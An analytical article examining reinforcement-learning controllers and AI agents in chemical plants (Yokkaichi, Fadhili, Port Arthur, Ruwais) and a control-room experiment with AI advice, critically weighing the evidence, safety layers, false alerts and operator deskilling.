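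Pₜ₊₁(s,a) = Pₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) · [r + γ·Vₜ(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = (1/η) · log Σₐ exp(η·Pₜ(s,a))

T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s) is the value of state s. The new preference is the old one, minus the value of the present state, plus the reward and the discounted value of the next state. The controller then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(η·P(s,a)).

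Suppose the level is slightly high and the program is equally likely to close a valve by one step or leave it alone. If η is 1 and the last term of the update is 1 for closing the valve and 0 for leaving it, one update raises the probability of closing from 50 to 73 per cent. Two more updates with the same result raise it to 88 and then 95 per cent. If the second update instead gives the opposite result, the probability returns to 50 per cent. A program that always followed its latest estimate would go to 100 per cent after the first update and to zero after an opposite second one.

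This caution is one reason the method needs few trials. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, describes the usual difficulty, in which poor estimates from few samples cause overly large policy changes that can make learning diverge. Small changes keep new samples close to old ones, so the program needs good estimates only for the region where it is working.

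The kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are, reduces the computation further. The program calculates its preferences by comparing a new situation with stored samples, so it does not have to cover every possible combination of sensor readings. Cui used the method to train a robot hand to unscrew a bottle cap, a task with 32 state variables and 625 possible actions.

The factorial part helps when there are many valves. Ten valves with five settings each have almost ten million combinations, but a program that can treat the valves separately has only 50 settings to consider. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) split the actions this way to control an entire simulated plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*. The split probably matters much less with two valves at Yokkaichi.

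Yokogawa says FKDPP needs about 30 trials. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of its inventors, attributes the low number to the plant-control knowledge that Yokogawa builds in, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022). This explanation is probably at least partly right, so the figure should not be expected to hold for a process that the engineers understand poorly. The low number is also of limited importance, because the trials run on a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and the rest of the work takes far longer. The Yokkaichi project ran for 18 months, and Gopalakrishnan gives one to two years as typical.

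The penalty keeps each change small, but Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021) point out in *Cautious Policy Programming* that methods of this type do not guarantee that any single update is an improvement, and that a policy that gets worse during learning can be physically dangerous in real applications. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022), working with Yokogawa, later reported steady improvement even with badly chosen parameters, again on a vinyl acetate process, in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*. At Yokkaichi the team dealt with the danger of a worsening policy more simply, by having the program learn on a simulator and checking the result before letting it control the column.

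### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa and the plant's engineers built the simulator from design information and operating data. Once FKDPP had produced a controller, they compared its moves with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. According to Yokogawa, their questions included whether the control was stable, whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions.

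If the engineers found the model's behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they sent it back for more training. This is a demanding rule, because even a controller that scores well can be sent back if its behaviour is hard to explain. The rule addresses the problem Dow's Brian Ashcraft described, where operators have to switch off a system they cannot explain.

Checking the model against records is limited because they show only what happened after the operators' moves. Where the model would have acted differently, only the simulator could predict the outcome. The model had also learned in that simulator, so an error in it would affect both the controller and this part of the check.

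In the next stage, which lasted six months, the model recommended valve settings for the real column, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If the recommendations came as often as the operators' own adjustments had, the operators reviewed about 17,000 of them. Sakura credited this period with reducing the risk and helping the operators understand and trust the model.

The companies do not report what share of the recommendations the operators rejected during those six months. That share, along with the reasons for the rejections, would be the most useful result of the trial. When operators screen a model's recommendations, a trial tests the model and the operators together, so it shows little about how the model behaves alone unless someone records the rejections and corrects the model for them.

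In January 2022 the team connected the model directly to the valves. Rule-based limits restricted what it could do, the DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems remained in place. The plant also had a plan for AI malfunctions, and operators could stop the model and return to normal DCS operation. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", and the other protections did not depend on the model working.

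The division of labour was also sensible, with Yokogawa building the model and the plant's owner assessing its safety and validity. However, Yokogawa's project head and the plant's production engineering manager had served together on the committee that wrote the Japanese government's guidelines on AI in plant safety, and the ministry responsible for those guidelines subsidised the project.

Operators still had doubts after reviewing the AI's recommendations for six months. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production staff recalls getting several calls during the first 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was making valve moves they had not thought of. Either the model's moves in closed loop differed from those they had seen, or seeing suggestions on a screen had not prepared them for watching the valves move.

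The calls are reassuring because they show that these operators were still paying attention to the controller. But the operators were supposed to be able to stop the model themselves, and some felt they needed permission. Calling first may be harmless in a slow process like this one, but the delay would matter if a fault developed within a few minutes. If operators hesitate to press the stop button, it gives less protection than the safety case assumes. ENEOS Materials reports no manual takeover in the 35 days, so the callers evidently left the model running. A plant that copies this design should tell operators in writing that they may stop the model first and explain afterwards.

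### The results and who measured them

The first test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies had set a minimum of 30 days for success and ended the run at 35 because the unit was due for annual maintenance. According to ENEOS Materials, no one had to take over and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa was slightly less definite, writing that "basically, no human intervention was required".

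Operation resumed after the shutdown and continued for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feed composition changed daily. The companies reported stable levels and no problems, and in March 2023 they announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura said it had caused no model-related problems through regular shutdowns and maintenance. A fault that appears once a year would have had several chances to appear in that time, so this is better evidence than the first 35 days.

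The best-known result is a cut of about 40 per cent in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were, for example, a third of the column's total steam use, the total would have fallen by about 13 per cent. Gopalakrishnan says that the customer calculated the saving. This is better than a vendor's estimate, but ENEOS Materials also had good reason to want the project to succeed. The comparison is also between two different periods, so differences in the weather, the production rate or the supply of waste heat could have made the saving look larger or smaller than it was.

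Even so, a large improvement is believable. An operator who also runs several other pieces of equipment can visit the two valves every 15 minutes at best, and plant staff said that a person could not operate both at the same time. A controller can adjust both continuously. Much of the gain may therefore come from automating the column, and a trial against another automatic controller would show how much comes from reinforcement learning.

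It is also unclear how many models produced the record. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022 after the maintenance shutdown. Both can be true if the modifications were made at a different time. But if the model changed in April, the 35-day test and the year that followed involved two different controllers, and the second had a shorter record than the headline suggests.

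### Fadhili and Evonik Oxeno

Yokogawa has since used FKDPP on a larger problem at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents, each a separate learned controller, run a unit that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* describes how the agents were introduced in three phases, each adding sections of the unit until they controlled the core process. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to its own control system. The published description does not include a period in which operators entered the agents' recommendations by hand.

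Several agents are harder to check than one because retraining one means the others no longer operate in the conditions they were trained in. Adding agents in phases helps because engineers can see how each one behaves before adding the next, but strictly speaking the team should retest the whole group after any change to an agent. In late 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way, the companies announced initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam.

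Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals company, took a different approach to a problem much like the one at Yokkaichi. It makes 1-butene, which also has to be separated from hydrocarbons with similar properties, and the separation uses a lot of energy. Its decision-support model, COMPAS, is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Evonik explained in its company magazine in November 2026 that COMPAS sends recommendations to a dashboard and the operator makes the final decision.

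COMPAS also learned from simulation. The team built a conventional process model from physical laws and laboratory data, checked it against operating data, and used it to generate more than one million operating scenarios. The team then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second, while the original calculations could take hours. The scenarios include conditions that appear rarely or never in the plant's records.

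| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili | Marl and Antwerp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the valves | One learned model, within fixed limits | Several learned models | Operators, with advice |
| Reported savings | About 40% of the steam formerly used to hold the level | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | About 6% of steam per unit of product |
| Source of the figures | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa | Initial results from Yokogawa and Aramco | Evonik |

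The savings in the table have different baselines, so they do not show that closed-loop control saves more than advice. The choice between the two probably depends more on the kind of decision. COMPAS looks for the most efficient operating point, a decision an operator can consider for a few minutes. The Yokkaichi valves need adjusting so often that an operator who approved every move would do nearly as much work as before and have little time to think about each one.

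Keeping a person in charge at Marl does not guarantee a real check either. According to Evonik, operators of such plants often keep a safety margin to ensure product quality, and COMPAS saves energy by finding the best balance between quality and energy use. An operator can tell whether a recommended temperature is unusual or would break an operating limit, but cannot recalculate an optimum based on a million scenarios. The operator's approval checks safety and common sense, and the engineers who validated the physical model remain responsible for whether the advice is good.

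### What an outsider would need to see

Nobody independent appears to have audited the Yokkaichi results. The project has won the company president's award at ENEOS Materials, and its algorithm has won Japan's Prime Minister's Prize and a Chemical Processing award judged by engineers working in the industry. Award judges assess novelty and importance from an application, whereas an auditor would want the hourly level, valve positions and steam flow from before and after January 2022, and a log of every time an operator stopped or overrode the model. Yokogawa now sells the technology as a service, so it would benefit from publishing such a log if the record is as good as the two companies say.

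The log would matter most for rare upsets. The companies report how the controller handled routine changes in weather and feed, but not whether a transmitter ever failed, the waste heat stopped or the feed was interrupted, or what the controller did if so. Yokogawa says only that the technology can deal with unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". A faulty level reading is an obvious worry after Texas City, since a controller that relies on the transmitter will move the valves the wrong way. The rule-based limits would restrict the damage, and the interlocks would stop it, provided they read a different instrument.

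Suppose the column has one serious upset a month. Six months of supervised operation would have included six. If the model handled all six correctly, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than 39 per cent of upsets. Four years without a failure would reduce that limit to about 6 per cent, a little better than the usual failure rate of 1 in 10 for an operator answering an alarm. But the count starts again with each new model. Staff at Yokkaichi are already building one, because they want to hold the level within 2 per cent of its target instead of the current 5. They say they can go back to the current model if the new one does not work. That is a sound precaution, but failures during serious upsets may take years to show up.

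Operators may also lose the skills they need to take over from the AI. Staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries about the AI because they could stop it and return to normal DCS operation. For this column, however, normal operation meant a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, using judgement that earlier automation had been unable to replace. That was a reasonable fallback in 2022, when every operator did the job daily. After more than four years, some operators may hardly have done it, and the company cites the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for using AI. Bainbridge's argument applies closely here, since an operator who is out of practice will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

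Some of the staff say that the model makes moves no human would have thought of and that operators can learn from watching it, a benefit she did not consider. Watching it may improve their understanding of the column, but it does not maintain their skill in controlling it by hand.

Her remedy would reduce the steam saving at Yokkaichi only slightly. If operators ran the column by hand for one hour in each 12-hour shift and used as much steam as before in that hour, the saving would fall from 40 to about 37 per cent. The plant could also let them practise on the simulator used to train the model, including on failures that would be dangerous to try on a real column full of butadiene. The companies describe neither practice in their accounts of the project.

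## Borouge: AI agents that predict and correct abnormal conditions

Honeywell, an American maker of plant control systems, has built software for detecting and correcting abnormal conditions, whereas the learned controller at Yokkaichi does one routine job on one column. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant warns and advises operators. Its newer platform, Experion Cognition, can also correct problems through AI agents, programs that each look for one type of problem and carry out a response. Borouge, a plastics producer in Abu Dhabi, began trials of automatic correction on a running plant at its Ruwais complex in 2025.

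### Warnings at Port Arthur

In October 2024 Honeywell (2024) announced work with Chevron on AI guidance for refinery operators, and TotalEnergies, the French oil company, started a pilot of the assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The TotalEnergies pilot is better documented because the company's own engineers have described it at Honeywell's user conferences.

The pilot covers a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil residue until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. Its compressor runs on steam, so when a power fluctuation upsets the boilers, steam pressure dips, the compressor stops and the refinery has to burn gas in a flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting steam to less important equipment if they know early enough.

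According to Control's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the software warned of five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead. The target was 10 to 15 minutes, though the company would like 15 to 25. In Control's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, said that by June 2026 warnings were coming 10 to 18 minutes ahead and operators had acted on at least two of them.

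Klein also reported on two models that were each about 75 per cent accurate. TotalEnergies dropped the one that predicted when operators would switch coke drums, because switching also depends on conditions the model does not cover. The company thinks well of the other, which predicts when coke needs to be cleared from the heater tubes. This happens every 28 to 30 days, so a rough forecast still helps people plan.

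Another function guides operators on alarms from more than 300 measurement points by showing what happened on earlier occasions and which response worked best. TotalEnergies' specialists validated the guidance, which was still under evaluation in June. These functions all provide decision support. Honeywell put the assistant on general sale in March (Honeywell, 2026).

### What the agents may do on their own

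Control's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes three kinds of agent. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while their readings stay within normal limits, so no ordinary alarm sounds. The faulty level reading at Texas City was of this type. Another uses machine learning on past data to find unusual behaviour across connected equipment, and the third follows fixed rules. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, or prompts engineers for input where no procedure exists. Colin Hams, the Honeywell manager responsible for the product, said that the plant's specialists verify every situation before operators see it, because a model that generated its answers during an upset could make something up.

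Honeywell's staff describe the need for approval differently. Graeme Laycock, in Control's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), said that the software makes changes the user has agreed to, and that the user can pause it and review its plan. Hams said it can act in closed loop, for example by replacing a drifted sensor's value with a calculated one. Control's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) mentions both guidance and autonomous execution of "approved actions". These accounts are probably consistent if engineers approve actions during setup and the plant decides which ones must still wait for an operator.

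Russ Ford of Honeywell writes in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026) that an agent at Ruwais found and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". He calls this closed-loop operation and the furthest step so far. The companies' announcements do not list the actions the agent could take, the equipment it ran or the number of times an operator stepped in.

Approving actions in advance leaves part of the decision unchecked. Engineers can confirm that a response is right for a frozen transmitter, but during operation the software still has to establish that the transmitter is frozen, since a steady reading may also mean that the level is steady. Engineers at Yokkaichi had to validate a stream of valve moves, whereas here they have to validate a diagnosis, and they have fewer examples to test it on for rarer faults.

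Honeywell is more cautious with a related product for buildings. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told Fortune that the company had not opened that platform's autonomous mode and would probably keep people in the loop for two to three years (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Overheating an office is a much smaller risk than an upset in a petrochemical plant, but plants have stronger safeguards. Honeywell keeps the plant agents on hardware separate from the core control system, and the Experion system has no access to the safety controller by default.

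### Measured and projected results

Borouge announced the project in June 2025. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) gives the aim as the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. In January 2026 the company declared the proof of concept complete, and it reported in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) that the results "indicate the potential" for gains. According to Investing News Network's *Honeywell Technologies Launches Forge Plant Cognition with Dangote*, Honeywell has since made an estimate for a different product, Forge Plant Cognition, at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, but expressly does not guarantee it.

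| Where | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Port Arthur, steam pressure | Five dips predicted, 12 minutes ahead on average | Count from the pilot, which Honeywell called preliminary |
| Several pilots of the assistant | Warnings 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, on average | Honeywell's average, with no count of events |
| Ruwais | Up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime, up to 15% lower operating costs | Potential, inferred from the trial |
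| Dangote | More than $60 million a year | Honeywell's estimate, before the cost of the software |

The warning times are measurements, but an average gives little information about the shortest warnings, which matter most to an operator. The Ruwais percentages are harder to use because the companies do not define efficiency or give a baseline. A 20 per cent cut in downtime can have a small effect on output. If a unit is down 5 per cent of the time, the cut would reduce its downtime to 4 per cent and raise its output by about 1 per cent.

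Steadier operation could add more. Hams puts the difference in performance between shifts at 10 to 25 per cent. If shifts are spread evenly between the worst and the best, and the software raised them all to match the best, average performance would rise by about 5 to 14 per cent. A gain of 20 per cent would need another source too.

Borouge's 2026 production cannot show whether the Honeywell trial worked, because regional disruption held the plants to 60 per cent of capacity in the second quarter and 76 per cent in the third, according to WAM's *Borouge reports 22% increase in Q3 sales volumes* (2026). Company-wide savings cannot show this either, since Borouge credited its digital projects with $573 million in 2024, before the trial began.

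Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June and planned to sell it from the third quarter. On 5 November, *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), published by the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, WAM, still described the Ruwais work as a proof of concept completed earlier in the year, with the same potential gains. By then, Borouge International, the group formed from Borouge, Borealis and NOVA Chemicals, had also signed a partnership with Emerson, a competitor of Honeywell in control systems.

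Everything known about the two products comes from Honeywell and its customers. Control's *Honeywell Users Group* (2026) listing marks its reports from the June 2026 conference as sponsored. Klein's account is the most useful of these reports, partly because it includes a use that TotalEnergies gave up.

### The arithmetic of false alerts

TotalEnergies and Honeywell do not report the number of false alerts, which is needed to judge how useful the warnings are. For example, a day has 144 ten-minute windows. If real upsets begin in two of them, a model that detects 90 per cent of upsets and raises a false alert in 2 per cent of the quiet windows would produce 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alerts and 142 × 0.02 = 2.8 false ones a day, so only about two alerts in five would be real.

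This model classifies 97.9 per cent of the windows correctly, which is less than the 98.6 per cent a model would score by never raising an alert. Accuracy figures such as Klein's 75 per cent therefore need to come with the number of missed events and false alerts.

Rarer events make the problem worse. The five dips at Port Arthur fell within roughly six months, or about 26,000 windows. At a 2 per cent false-alert rate, the operators would have seen about 500 false warnings and four or five true ones. The false-alert rate would have to be about 1 in 5,000 windows or lower to keep false warnings from outnumbering true ones. Klein says the operators value the tool, so the real rate was probably far below 2 per cent.

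An operator who knows that most alerts are false will sensibly check each one before acting. If a check takes four minutes, a 12-minute warning leaves eight minutes to act and a 5-minute warning leaves one. Ten models like the one in the example would raise 46 alerts a day, which would take about three hours to check. Lichtenberg reports that 90 to 95 per cent of security alarms were false in the building where Honeywell tested its building platform, and that eight or nine people per shift cleared them. Control rooms do not have that many people to spare, so alerts would go unchecked.

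Engineers can make the model less sensitive. If detection falls to 70 per cent and false alerts to 0.5 per cent, the operator gets 1.4 true alerts and 0.7 false ones a day, and such alerts are much easier to trust. But the model now misses about four upsets a week instead of one or two, and operators who trust the alerts more are less likely to be watching when the model misses an upset. A process engineer should choose between these settings, because the choice depends on the consequences of a missed upset on that particular unit. It would also help to have operators open each alarm the software has sorted and record whether they agree, as Honeywell's building platform allows.

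### How advice can remove a layer of protection

The distillation column example in the first section gave 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ accidents a year. The second factor is the operator's chance of failing to respond to an alarm. This value assumes the operator can recognise an upset that the other layers have missed.

Suppose the pressure rises and the assistant fails to detect it. The ordinary alarm sounds, but the operator checks the assistant, sees nothing unusual and concludes that the alarm is faulty. The operator's response depends on the model that missed the upset, so it no longer counts as independent. Without credit for that response, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per year, or one accident per 100,000 years. This is ten times the original frequency and exceeds Purdue's target for an accident that could kill several people. If the operator defers to the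 model only half the time, the operator's failure probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the accident frequency is 5.5 times the original.

An agent that acts can also cause the upset. For example, a working pressure transmitter could show a real rise, but the agent could classify the transmitter as drifting and substitute a calculated, normal value. The controller would then do nothing because it receives the normal value. If the alarm and the operator's screen use the same value, the operator has no reason to respond. One wrong substitution every ten years would add 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, ten times the original total.

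The agent would also correct some genuine sensor faults, but even if it prevented every ordinary loop failure, it would remove only the original risk of 10⁻⁶ a year. In this example, it makes the column safer only if wrong substitutions happen less than once in 100 years, and a pilot of a year or two is too short to demonstrate that. The plant can avoid most of the problem by running the alarm from a second transmitter whose value the agents cannot replace. Honeywell's separation of the safety controller matters even more, because it keeps the same error from also disabling the shutdown.

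Earlier warnings may also tempt a company to claim more credit for its operators. Purdue's course requires about 20 minutes for an operator's response. If an alarm leaves only 12 minutes, a model that predicts the upset 10 minutes before the alarm gives the operator enough time, but only when it detects the upset. If the model misses 10 per cent of upsets and the operator fails to respond correctly to 10 per cent of its warnings, the combined failure probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly twice the usual allowance of 0.1. The prediction is still useful, but the company should not count on it in the safety case.

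### Wider responsibilities and fewer veterans

Honeywell presents Experion Cognition as a way of "increasing the operator's scope of responsibilities" and letting less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. The first argument for it is that many workers will soon retire. Hams expects about 40 per cent of the industrial workforce to retire within a decade, and Chemical Processing cites a Deloitte forecast that roughly 20 per cent of the chemical workforce will retire by 2030. The Oil & Gas Journal reports that TotalEnergies also faces a shortage of skilled labour at Port Arthur.

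The other reason is operator overload. According to Hams, an operator can supervise hundreds of variables when a unit is steady but can follow only three to five during an abnormal event, when manual interventions may rise from a few an hour to hundreds. Honeywell, the vendor, links human factors to 40 per cent of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns. Although that figure comes from a vendor, operators do get overloaded, and software that dealt with the simpler faults during an upset would free them to work on the difficult one.

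An operator whose agents resolve most upsets cannot necessarily take on more equipment. Suppose a unit has ten upsets a month and the agents resolve nine. The company then gives one operator three such units. The operator now handles three upsets a month instead of ten and looks underused. But the operator gets practice on each unit only once a month, on an upset the agents could not resolve. And if a shared boiler fails, all three units lose steam at once. At Texas City, the operator starting up the tower was already running three units alone.

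Practitioners also worry about this loss of practice. Dave Strobhar told Chemical Processing that operators had already become rusty under conventional advanced control, and that AI can act only on what it can measure. Dow's Brian Ashcraft said a recommendation may leave out why a unit is underperforming. A heat exchanger may be restricting it, an instrument may be plugged or the feed may have changed, and the same corrective move has different consequences downstream in each case. Klein found Port Arthur's alarm guidance most valuable to new operators, the group Ashcraft worries about.

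Peter Davis, an engineering director at Honeywell, said it usually takes years of dealing with equipment failures and disturbances to become an expert. Operators whose software handles these events will not get that experience, although the software depends on experts to verify its responses. Verification also takes many hours. If a specialist needs half an hour to check each alarm, the 300 at Port Arthur's coker would take about 150 hours. If all 47 of the refinery's process units had as many, the total would be about 7,000 hours, or four years of one person's work, and every modification to a unit would require repeating part of the checking.

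A company can still use the agents to make a hard job easier, and new operators may learn from good explanations. Experiments can test how large these benefits are, and one control-room experiment on formaldehyde production has measured some effects of AI advice on operators. Before a plant widens an operator's responsibilities, it should use a training simulator to test whether the operator can handle an upset that affects all of their units with the agents switched off.

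## The formaldehyde plant experiment: operators with and without AI advice

Forty-eight volunteers, all students or staff of the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant while parts of it failed. All of them had alarms and written procedures on a screen, and 25 also had an AI adviser that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, found that people with the adviser reacted much faster to two of the three faults, but gave poorer answers when asked what was happening in the plant. The researchers suggested that over-reliance on the adviser might explain the poorer answers.

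The gain in speed is large and hard to dispute. The researchers never had the adviser give wrong advice on purpose, so over-reliance is only one possible explanation for the poorer answers. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering who had never worked as control room operators. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software runs the adviser's main model.

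### Three faults in a simulated plant

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg an hour of a 30 per cent formaldehyde solution by partly oxidising methanol with air. It has six sections and 80 alarms, some deliberately irrelevant. According to *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), each volunteer watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then handled the three faults in the same order, with 15 to 18 minutes for each.

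The first two faults affect the methanol storage tank. As a pump draws methanol out, nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls, and the tank can collapse inwards or suck in air, which forms a flammable mixture with methanol vapour. In the first fault, the automatic pressure control fails and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.

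The third fault is in the heat recovery section, and nobody can repair it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and then keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute while a flood of alarms comes in.

### How the adviser reaches a recommendation

The main part of the adviser is a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model that links measurements, possible faults, actions and consequences. It divides each quantity into ranges and stores, for each range, the probability of ending up there given the quantities it depends on. For the tank pressure these probabilities come from the gas law:

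P = M × 8,314 × 298 / (28 × V)

P is the pressure in pascals, M the mass of nitrogen in kilograms, V the volume of the gas space in cubic metres, 298 the temperature in kelvin and 28 the molecular mass of nitrogen. The researchers took 25 values within each range of M and V, calculated the pressures, and counted how many fell in each pressure range.

The adviser first checks whether the readings fit together. For two readings e₁ and e₂, it calculates

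conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) / P(e₁ and e₂)]

A positive conflict value means that the readings occur together less often than they would by chance. Suppose the controller is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 3 per cent of the time, and both are true 0.2 per cent of the time. The conflict is ln(0.95 × 0.03 / 0.002) = 2.7, so something is wrong. The model then tests whether a fault explains the readings. If the controller is faulty 0.2 per cent of the time, and automatic mode, low flow and a faulty controller coincide 0.19 per cent of the time, the conflict drops to ln(0.95 × 0.03 × 0.002 / 0.0019) = −3.5. The fault explains the readings, and the adviser reports it.

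Next, the model predicts the pressure over the following ten minutes, one minute at a time, for each available action. It multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. The researchers estimated the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so an action that leaves a 1 per cent chance of one has an expected cost of $10,000.

For the first fault, the model recommends switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. Producing 3,000 kg of formaldehyde takes at least 3,200 kg of methanol, or about 4 cubic metres, so 4 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour would roughly replace what the pump removes and stop the pressure from falling. A higher flow would bring the pressure back up.

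A second model, a reinforcement learning agent trained to keep measurements close to their set points, supplies the exact figure. Each kind of fault has its own agent. Here the agent's value was 5.6, which lies inside the range, so the adviser displayed it. If the value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

### What the range protects against

The rule is simple, and a similar one would suit many learned controllers. The agent is a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow, but the rule limits its recommendations to a range that is acceptable under the physical model. An engineer can check this range without understanding the network.

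The rule does not protect against a wrong diagnosis. The same diagnosis selects both the range and the agent, and they use the same pressure reading, so a frozen transmitter would distort both. They also share the same physics, because the influence diagram and the simulator come from the same equations. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent instruments. The rule also does not guarantee a good value, since a flow of 4.1 would pass but barely raise the pressure.

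Narrower ranges would help, but they quickly make the model larger. If a quantity depends on two others and all three have ten ranges, the model needs a table of 1,000 probabilities. Doubling the number of ranges raises this to 8,000, and the model repeats its calculation for every minute it predicts. For the third fault, the researchers considered a model of the entire process infeasible within their project and built a smaller one for that scenario alone, but a real plant would need many such models.

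Someone also has to check the range itself. When Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe the pressure formula, they give the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius and call 28 the molecular mass of methanol. The calculation is still right because the numbers are correct for nitrogen at room temperature, but an equally small error in the tables would shift the range without warning.

### Faster reactions

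The researchers had usable times for 21 people in each group. Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the volunteer switches the affected control from automatic to manual. Response time runs until the volunteer makes the decisive adjustment. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05.

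| Fault | Measure | Without advice | With advice | Probability if no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | Reaction | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| | Response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| | Response | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| 3. Cooling | Reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| | Response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

Part of the gain probably comes from earlier warning. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a second analysis of the same two groups, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain that the adviser could identify the cause of a fault before any alarm sounded. The volunteers without it had to wait for the alarm, find the right procedure and read it. A third group with an earlier alarm but no recommendation would have shown how much of the gain came from the recommendation.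 The measure also favours the group with the adviser, because the adviser's first instruction was to switch to manual.

Individual times varied widely around the averages. For the first fault, the standard deviation was 131 seconds with advice, around a mean of 107, compared with only 46 seconds without it. Some people with advice must have acted almost at once, while others took several minutes.

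For the third fault, a longer response time may be better. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis that includes 87 of the 92 participants in the wider experiment, defines response time for this fault as survival time, meaning how long the operator kept the reactor under control. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, the people with advice lost control 108 seconds sooner on average. The gap is not significant, but it is in the opposite direction from the other results.

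### Fewer failures are harder to show

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with advice. For the tank faults, this is another measure of speed. They rate the fastest quarter of recoveries as optimal, the next quarter as good and the rest as poor, so half of the volunteers are rated poor even if everyone saves the tank.

The 2025 analysis measured failures directly, counting a volunteer as failing if the tank reached a shutdown or, in the third scenario, if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. AI advice made no significant difference to the failure rate for any of the three faults. It did make the consequences less severe in the second scenario, where delay lets air into the tank, so speed evidently helped somewhat there. Overall, though, reaction time did not help predict who would fail. The number of alarms that went off was the best single predictor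 in one of the two statistical models and the second best in the other.

The wider experiment had four groups, each with more support than the one before. Amazu and colleagues used the two models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the third fault the models disagree:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoloured alarms, paper procedures | 0.22 | 0.31 |
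| Alarms coloured by priority, paper procedures | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Coloured alarms, procedures on screen | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Coloured alarms, procedures on screen, AI advice | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The last two rows show the groups that Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared. A gap of 0.05 between groups of 21 people is about one person, so neither model shows that the advice helped or harmed. Colouring the alarms by priority gave the only significant reduction in failures between successive groups, also in the third scenario. The researchers ran dozens of comparisons, so this result could also be due to chance. But colour coding is cheap, and a plant should probably do it before buying an adviser.

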